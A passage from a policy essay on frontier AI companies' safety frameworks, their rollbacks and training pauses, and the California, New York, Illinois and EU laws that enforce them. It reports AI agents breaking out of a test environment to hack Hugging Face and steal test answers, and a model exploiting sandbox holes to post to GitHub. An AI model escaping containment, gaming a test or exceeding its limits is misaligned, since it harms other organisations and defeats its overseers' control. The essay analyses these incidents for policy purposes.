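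Nobody has measured the real payoffs, but Amodei implies in his essay that they are closer to the first game. He argues that a company can profit from responsible practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that commercial competition pushes in the opposite direction.

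Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the recruiting effect useful but doubts the strategy. By competing to build the most advanced AI, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to build it faster, and he thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. In terms of the game, he questions whether two strict companies would be safe enough. The payoffs leave that out because they cover only the companies' gains and losses, not the harm to everyone else.

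### Changes at Google DeepMind and elsewhere

Google DeepMind has mostly broadened its framework. Its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. The third, published in September 2025, added thresholds for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It also expanded the company's oversight of models it uses internally, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Version 3.1 added the lower tracked levels and tightened security against misuse.

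Five months before Google added manipulation to its framework, OpenAI removed persuasion from its own and said it would handle the subject through its other policies. OpenAI may manage the risk just as well that way, but its framework no longer sets a threshold at which a persuasive model needs extra safeguards. Because the two largest changes on this subject went in opposite directions, neither steady tightening nor steady loosening describes the industry.

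The trend in pledges to pause is clearer. The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies found that four leading companies had weakened theirs. The institute isn't a neutral judge of how much companies should promise, because it campaigns on the dangers of AI and in 2023 organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. But the pledges are public, so readers can check the finding by comparing the old and new wording.

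GovAI had warned in March that other companies might use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That may have happened, but four cases don't prove it, because companies that face the same competitors may reach the same decision independently. OpenAI's competitor clause came ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, so it can't have been a reaction to it.

### Safeguards that companies built and kept

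The best evidence against drift is that companies have built expensive safeguards and kept most of them. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters for weapons requests, which it turned on in May 2025, and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. It also says that some companies now use similar filters. Version 3.0 of the policy did not lower any safeguard already in place, as GovAI confirms, but Anthropic later narrowed what its filters block.

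Anthropic is judging its own success here, and it might have built the filters anyway. But if the policy did cause it to build them, that is also an argument against version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky explains that such policies were originally meant, in part, to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A rule against releasing a model until its filters are ready creates more urgency than a goal the company may miss. Anthropic hopes that publishing its goals and grading its progress will have much the same effect.

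OpenAI has gone further than building filters. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI used the time to secure its training systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the time of the announcement. Forlini (2026) also reported the pause in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

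OpenAI gave two reasons, only one of which came from its framework. There had been a hack involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. It also estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, an overhead that a company interested only in speed would avoid.

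Anthropic soon followed, and in September Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described it as the second leading AI company to reveal a temporary pause. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its behaviour. Lotz reported Amodei as saying that no security incident had caused the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

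So two companies that had kept the option to lower their standards slowed down anyway, and Anthropic did so within months of dropping its promise. This weakens the claim that only the promise could make Anthropic stop. It also weakens Anthropic's argument, because the company decided it could accept a delay in a race it describes as very close.

The pauses are weaker evidence about what either company would do if stopping meant losing the lead. Both were short, and both companies chose when to resume. OpenAI's came after an embarrassing hack, and Anthropic announced the six-week delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when it had reason to impress investors and lawmakers. Amodei also rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

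He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Version 3.4 of its policy requires neither the waiting period nor a repeat of the delay, so Anthropic could abandon both without publishing a new version of the policy, which would be its tenth.

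## Laws and government pacts that hold AI companies to their own frameworks

Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce its 14-day waiting period, but a California law has made some such promises enforceable since January 2026. The law requires the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek a fine from any that don't. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The European Union lets companies either follow a published code or show in some other way that they meet its rules.

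### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. All of these developers must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents. Only large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also write a framework.

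The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

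A company must describe its approach to ten topics. It must explain how it sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it heavily inside the company. It must also cover the security of model weights, its response to incidents, its use of outside evaluators, its internal governance and the risks from models it uses itself. Finally, it must explain how it draws on national, international and industry standards, and when it updates the framework.

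California's legislature let each company decide what its framework promises, and the state enforces those promises as written. Suppose one company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and another promises to do so "where appropriate". If both release a model without testing it, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the public faces the same danger from both.

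This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no official in California approves a framework.

The company can also rewrite its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. Nobody has to accept the justification. A company that wants to launch a model without finishing its promised tests could therefore amend the promise first. Outsiders might not see the new wording until after the launch, though the company must publish a report with each new model that summarises the steps it took under its framework. A court might also decide that a change doesn't count until the company publishes it.

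The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow its own framework, fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a misleading statement about its safety practices. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but don't face this penalty.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it would have required yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Penalties for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million.

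### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York copied most of California's text into its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers.

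| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the company must write | How it "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
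| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Federal rules a company may follow instead | On incident reporting only | On incident reporting only | For the whole act, if the federal rules also require audits |

The federal option gives companies a small choice of compliance route within each law. They can use it only after officials designate a federal rule at least as strict as the state's incident-reporting rules.

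The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have set a minimum safety standard by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that version before any company had to comply with it, and the replacement, which takes effect in January, contains no such ban. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the state also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

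New York's act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the law. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. The office can write rules that require more reporting or publication. A company needs the office's agreement to report on the risks of its internal models less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to name another reasonable schedule. But the office's power covers information, and the act doesn't authorise it to reject a framework for being too weak.

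Illinois went furthest on verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the company substantially complied, and assesses its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

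The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good, so a company could pass by promising very little and keeping that promise.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can designate other models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by an American think tank, finds that the EU covers more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any American state.

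The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out specific measures for meeting these duties. Under its chapter on safety and security, each company is to write its own framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office. A company may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance; otherwise, it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

This looks like comply-or-explain, because the Code is the default and a company that rejects it has to explain what it does instead. But the explanation has to meet a higher standard. A British company may tell its shareholders that it is doing less than the governance code recommends and why that suits it. An AI company that rejects the Code still has the same legal duties as one that signs, and it has to explain itself to a regulator that can fine it.

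The arrangement is closer to the choice Calcott modelled, between a general duty and a detailed standard. In that model, a firm that prefers the standard would be safer under the duty. But the result assumes the regulator can tell whether a firm has met the duty. If the Commission can't measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, a company that chooses its own means may persuade the Commission with a good document even if its safeguards are poor.

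Most of the leading Western companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to comply with the transparency and copyright rules by other means. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

These choices are weak evidence of how safe each company is. Meta may have had cheaper ways to meet the same duties, or it may have hoped that the Commission would find its own methods hard to judge. The Code also covers both safety and copyright, so a company could reject it for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. xAI avoided that ambiguity by accepting only the safety chapter.

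The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine these companies until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than California's $1 million. By early December the Commission had held this power for only four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will treat a signatory that falls short or what it will accept from a company that refused to sign.

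### Why a company might promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. They can weaken their frameworks, or they can write a cautious framework for the authorities and keep their ambitious promises in a separate policy that is not legally binding.

Let *V* be what a strict promise is worth to a company each year in customers, recruits and goodwill. Let *p* be the chance that the company breaks the promise, *d* the chance that someone proves it, and *L* the resulting loss, including the fine, legal costs and bad publicity. A strict promise in the legal framework is worth

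*V* − *p* × *d* × *L*.

Suppose *V* is $2 million and *p* is 20 percent. If the company moves the promise to a voluntary policy, the company avoids the legal loss, but the promise is worth only $1.6 million because people trust it less.

| | Promise in the legal framework | Promise in a voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|
| *L* is $5 million, *d* is 10% | $1.9 million | $1.6 million |
| *L* is $50 million, *d* is 10% | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |
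| *L* is $5 million, *d* is 60% | $1.4 million | $1.6 million |

If a company would lose little by being caught breaking a promise, and is unlikely to be caught, it leaves the promise where the state can enforce it. A larger loss or a better chance of detection, which audits provide, leads the company to move the promise somewhere the state can't enforce it. Tougher enforcement can therefore leave fewer promises in the documents it is meant to enforce.

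An audit could also make the company more careful. If *p* falls to 5 percent in the last row, the promise is worth $1.85 million in the legal framework, and the company will leave it there as long as the extra care costs less than $250,000. The effect of enforcement depends on whether it is cheaper for the company to keep the promise or to move it. If the law required the strict promise, moving it would not help the company.

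On this reasoning, California's low penalty is less of a flaw than it seems because, although it does little to deter companies from breaking their frameworks, it also gives them little reason to avoid writing strict ones.

### Separate documents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has separated its legal compliance commitments from its voluntary ones. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published less than two weeks before the law took effect, announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary, describing what the company thinks best practice should be "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements."

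The division fits the prediction, but it also has an innocent explanation. A company trying out new safety practices may not want to risk a lawsuit each time one fails, and a legal document has to follow the structure of several laws. If Anthropic had to put every aspiration into its legal framework, it might publish fewer of them.

The legal document covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy two months later, as well as offensive hacking, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, so it isn't the weaker of the two in every respect. But a long list of risks doesn't guarantee strict safeguards, and it would be more useful to compare what each document obliges Anthropic to do when a model crosses a threshold.

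Anthropic argued at the time that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning commitments as competition grew. In February 2026, it publicly dropped its own promise to pause and gave its reasons. SB 53 would have allowed this even if the promise had been in the legal framework, because the law requires only that companies disclose such a change and explain it.

OpenAI's separate legal document builds on its Preparedness Framework, so the two are more closely tied than Anthropic's equivalent documents. More of OpenAI's promises may therefore be enforceable, depending on how much of the framework the legal document incorporates.

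A court could still refuse to treat a company's voluntary safety policy as separate from its framework. SB 53 defines a framework as documented technical and organisational protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a voluntary safety policy fits that description quite well. The attorney general might argue that the policy is part of the framework, whatever the company calls it. The company would reply that the law covers only the document it published to comply.

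### Minimum contents and misleading statements

SB 53 already contains weak forms of both usual remedies. It requires frameworks to address ten topics, so a company can't leave out security or internal use altogether, but it can address a topic without promising much. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about these risks because it doesn't think they matter. New York's requirement for detail would make such a framework longer, and perhaps more embarrassing for the company, without making the company safer.

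Rules about what a framework must contain would solve the problem only if they set a minimum for the company's conduct. For example, a law could require every company to test, before releasing a model, whether it could help someone make biological weapons, and let the company choose the test. But the main reason for letting companies write their own frameworks was that the legislature doesn't know enough to set such a minimum.

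The ban on misleading statements extends beyond the framework to any materially false or misleading statement a frontier developer makes about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, including statements in a voluntary policy. If Anthropic claimed in its voluntary policy that certain filters were running when it knew they weren't, the separate legal document wouldn't protect it.

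But the ban doesn't affect a company that honestly promises little. It also works poorly for promises about the future, because a company that sincerely expects to meet a goal and later misses it may not have lied. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company can therefore protect itself with words like "aim" and "expect", which are already common in voluntary policies.

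So the ban makes what a company says it is doing match what it does, but only a minimum standard could make the company do what it ought to do.

### An accusation against OpenAI and a hack that nobody had to report

SB 53 has had two prominent tests in its first year. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that the framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't seem to have them in place.

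OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, and that the extra safeguards applied only to some models with a high cyber rating. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the report released with the model.

The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a framework that the accused company wrote. If the framework can be read two ways, the company will choose the reading it has complied with, and it can publish a clarification on the day it releases the model. Courts sometimes read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If they read frameworks this way, companies would have a reason to write clearly, though they could also respond by promising less. Only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so the Midas Project could publicise its accusation but not take it to court.

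The second test was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents built on two OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and got into the company's systems. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that about 1,200 found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. At a hearing in August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

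SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, loss of control and tampering with or theft of model weights, count only if someone is hurt or killed. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked another company, but apparently injured no one.

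New York and Illinois use the same four definitions, so their 72-hour deadlines would have made no difference. The EU might have treated the hack differently, because its rules count disruption of infrastructure and violations of rights as well as deaths and large financial losses.

The public learned about the attack anyway, because Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI revealed its part five days later (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Arnold and Llerena take the episode as evidence that companies need stronger duties to share information. An escape that does little damage is a warning sign, like a gas leak on an oil platform, but companies won't have to report it under a law that covers only incidents with casualties.

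Other officials relied on older laws. In a joint letter on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues in other states wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its testing environment was isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Those laws apply regardless of what a company promises in its framework, so OpenAI couldn't have avoided them by promising less.

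OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it called for California to strengthen the law (Fortune, 2026). The company may have learned from the hack, and it may also have seen that a stricter law would bind its rivals.

### "Trust but verify"

The strongest argument for California's approach is that nobody yet knows what the rules should be. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may expose society to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that would let them choose better rules later. Because companies hold much of the expertise, they design their own safeguards, and they publish evidence for them that the government can check.

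*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that California trusts AI companies without verifying that they keep their promises. SB 53 provides no systematic way to check, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law doesn't require a company to act even if it discovers that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk. The group also objects that a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing a new version of its framework.

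The text of SB 53 supports much of this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal models, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company or demand the full test results. The strongest check is probably the protection for whistleblowers. A company may not punish employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must give them a way to report anonymously. This protection helps only if an employee notices the problem and is willing to report it.

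The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California shouldn't stop at SB 53, and that it needs better evaluators and more information about serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the law a good first step and mainly objects to making it the national standard, because Congress would find it much harder to update than a state legislature would. The Carnegie report discloses that some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports. That doesn't refute their argument, but it means they aren't all disinterested.

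They disagree about how long a state can rely on companies' promises before it builds the means to check them. The hack has strengthened the case for moving quickly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto the broader bill. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that the attorney general, who enforces SB 53, backed a tougher bill in December.

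That bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require independent verification of monthly safety reports. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that it would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies may devote to AI that improves itself. State officials would adjust the limit every quarter, and companies couldn't rewrite it as they can the promises in their own frameworks.

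### Pacts without legal force

The federal government has relied on agreements instead of laws. According to CSIS, an executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Unlike SB 53, these agreements give outsiders a chance to test a model before the public can use it, but they don't let the government stop a release.

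On 4 September, three state lawmakers, including Wiener, urged the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). That month, AI companies also signed a Joint Commitment with the White House. The commitment has no legal force, so breaking it isn't in itself an offence.

A joint promise can still help when each company is waiting for the others to become strict. But if each company would gain by secretly relaxing its safeguards, the promise does little unless someone verifies that they keep it.

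State law could make such a pact more binding. If a company copies the commitments into its framework, California can enforce them until the company amends the framework. If the company falsely claims to have kept them, it may break the ban on misleading statements. SB 53 also requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and a commitment that most of the industry has signed could plausibly count as one. A company could still say that it considered the practice and decided against it.

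The companies also help shape the laws that bind them. In October 2026, a draft bill by Anthropic leaked and caused a public dispute. Anthropic had already endorsed SB 53 and published its own proposal for a federal law in 2025. The 2025 proposal included public frameworks, reports on new models and a ban on lying about compliance. CSIS ranks it among the lightest of the nine approaches it compares, and was surprised that it left out measures to protect model weights from theft.

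CSIS also finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice have become law. One defense of this pattern is that companies know which safeguards are practical, and a law they can't follow doesn't protect anyone. But companies already write their own frameworks, and if they also help write the law on frameworks, they influence the penalties for breaking their own commitments.

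A federal law would matter more than any one state's. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. A federal law modelled on Anthropic's 2025 proposal would extend public frameworks to the whole country. But if it also overrode the state laws without requiring its own audit, it could remove the Illinois audit before the first auditor starts work in 2028.

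## Whether a choice of route suits catastrophic risk

Congress could also override the state laws with a stricter law that gives AI companies less choice in how they comply. Whether it should do so depends on an argument with four premises, which companies and lawmakers usually make in pieces.

1. A developer knows its own systems better than any regulator does.
2. Good safety practice changes faster than governments can write rules.
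3. Developers differ enough to need different safeguards.
4. If a developer chooses badly, someone will notice and the developer will correct the mistake.

The conclusion is that each developer should choose its own safeguards. The first three premises are reasons to expect developers to choose well. Only the fourth is about protecting the public when a developer chooses badly, so it matters most when a bad choice could kill thousands of people.

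### What developers know

The engineers who build a model usually understand it better than anyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) adds that the people who can run scientifically valid tests on frontier models increasingly work for private companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei draws the usual conclusion that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective.

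But a developer can know its model well without knowing how dangerous it is. It can see that the model describes a way to grow a pathogen, but judging whether the method would work takes people who study such weapons, and some of them work for governments and can't share what they know. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, accepts this for national security. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he says he wants federal agencies and national laboratories to help test models in that area. He also writes that progress is outpacing people's understanding of the technology, so even a developer that knows more than its regulator may know too little.

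Outsiders can also learn much of what a developer knows if they work inside the company. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to take in outside evaluators. If this arrangement works, the first premise supports giving regulators access rather than leaving the decision to the company.

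Expertise doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer calculates that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year, and everyone trusts the figure. The developer is the best source for that estimate, but it has no special standing to decide whether everyone else should accept the risk.

### How quickly rules go out of date

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it pointed out that models could now browse the web, run code and take many steps on their own. A law written in 2023 might have required developers to check each of a model's answers for dangerous content.

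OpenAI has since discovered a risk that a developer could have missed while fully complying with the imaginary law of 2023. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's unreleased models received conflicting instructions about where to post the result of an experiment. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting holes in its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, so that it could post the result on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI concluded that it had to monitor whole tasks, because a model can combine steps that look harmless into something harmful.

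The example is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute, but a weaker one against rules in general, because a legislature can set the goal and let a specialist body revise the tests. Hassabis suggests revising them perhaps every quarter at first. Tests revised on that schedule would be about six weeks old on average, compared with a year and a half if they were revised every three years.

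Amodei used to rely on the second premise. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so an early law could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required only transparency. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of what the company's Mythos model could do to other people's software.

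His change of mind doesn't make the premise false, since practice is still changing quickly. But a company that can improve its safeguards in a week can relax them just as quickly, so speed helps the public only if something ensures that the changes are improvements.

### Whether developers differ enough

Some differences between developers affect which safeguards work. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter every request, but a company that publishes its weights can't, because anyone who downloads them can remove the filter. A company that mainly uses its model for its own research needs to watch its AI agents more than its customers. A law that required one kind of filter would suit some of these companies and be useless for others.

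These reasons support allowing different safeguards but not different levels of risk, because a biological weapon is equally deadly whichever model helped to make it. If a developer finds safety unusually expensive, that justifies a higher risk only if the developer also bears that risk.

The worst developer also matters far more than the typical one. With the invented figures for the five chemical plants, four developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and the fifth has a 5 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

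1 − 0.999⁴ × 0.95 = 5.4%.

| What changes | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.4% | 42% |
| The four careful developers halve their risk | 5.2% | 41% |
| The careless developer cuts its risk to 1% | 1.4% | 13% |

Under free choice, the four careful developers could double their efforts every year and the public would hardly be safer.

The risks may not be independent. With these figures that makes little difference, because the chance of at least one catastrophe must be between the largest single risk, 5 percent, and the sum of all five, 5.4 percent. It makes more difference when the developers have similar levels of risk. If each of the five has a 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9 percent when their failures are independent, but only 1 percent when a shared flaw would make all five fail together. A variety of methods doesn't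 protect the public from a disaster that needs only one failure, though a variety of shares does protect an investor. The value of using different methods is that people can compare them and learn which work.

A worse problem is that one developer's choice can change another's risk. If the careless developer does well and the other four relax until each has a 1 percent risk, as they might in the two-company game, the total risk rises to 8.7 percent. A careful developer might also reduce the danger from a careless one, for instance by finding and reporting software flaws before anyone can exploit them.

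### Failures that come often and a failure that comes once

Frequent, small mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose a careless practice in food factories makes 100 people ill each year, and inspectors identify it after the tenth case. Ten people have fallen ill by then, but correcting the practice prevents about 100 more illnesses every year.

Suppose a careless practice at an AI developer creates a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year. On average, the catastrophe happens after about 20 years, and it is the first sign of trouble. Correcting the practice afterwards won't undo the harm. For example, nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. So the fourth premise, in its simple form, is false for such a practice.

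Companies can learn about a catastrophic risk before the catastrophe happens if smaller failures reveal it. After its model broke out to reach GitHub, OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards to detect and stop this kind of behaviour. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve, which would also give companies and regulators more to learn from.

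Near-misses can replace accidents as evidence about individual safeguards. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails in one attempt out of ten. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. An investigator needs only about 100 attempts to see roughly how often each safeguard fails, and can use those rates to estimate the risk of a catastrophe without waiting for one.

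But perhaps the same AI model runs all three, and one attempt in 500 defeats them together by exploiting a weakness they share. The true rate is then about 3 in 1,000. There is an 82 percent chance that the investigator's 100 attempts include none of these, so the estimate will probably be about a third of the true rate.

Some dangers also produce few visible near-misses. If a person downloads a model, tries to make a pathogen at home and fails, the developer won't hear about it. Incident reports are therefore more useful for escapes and hacking, which leave traces on computers, than for biological weapons.

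### What companies do when outsiders find a fault

The fourth premise also assumes that companies act on warnings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, tested this against the public record. It collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of these, 211 were bad news about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a hazard under the companies' own frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

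For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent, no company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, and tied it to the finding. Policymakers took up only 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in just one case.

These figures probably make companies look worse than they are. A company may fix a fault quietly, or fix it without crediting whoever found it, and the study would count neither. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have left 77 significant findings, or 43 percent of the total, without a proportionate response. The public also can't rely on quiet fixes, because it can't confirm them.

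Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools, including a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find. She warned that testing could become a box-ticking exercise, as some assessments in finance and aviation have.

### Tests that leave the answer open

A company can correct a bad choice only if it can recognise one, and the tests often don't settle the matter. Suppose experts think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model could help a novice make a weapon. The model then does well on a quick biology exam, as 95 percent of dangerous models would, but so would 90 percent of harmless ones. The chance that it is dangerous is now

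(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 31%.

The exam has moved the estimate by only one percentage point. A long laboratory trial could provide more information, but Anthropic found that newer models may be released before it ends.

After such a test, the developer may release the model if the rules require proof of danger to stop it, but not if they require the developer to prove that it is safe. Anthropic says that it has applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, which is to its credit. But a rival with the same results could do the opposite and truthfully say that nobody had proved any danger.

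The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, that the uncertainty in test results goes unreported, and that a certificate is of limited use if the system changes afterwards. Regulators would face the same uncertainty as companies, so this counts against confident rules as well as free choice. Because of that uncertainty, someone has to decide in advance what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe, and a developer with a product to sell is poorly placed to decide that impartially.

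### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

One way to let developers choose their own compliance route is to make them pay for the harm they cause. A company that expected to pay for all of it would weigh the danger to others as if it were its own, so the state could let the company choose its safeguards.

The trouble is that a company can't pay more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment has no effect on a defendant beyond its assets. If a precaution costs *c* a year and lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by *r*, a company that cares only about money will take it when

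*c* < *r* × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller).

Suppose the company is worth $100 billion, the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, and a precaution that costs $3 billion a year would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

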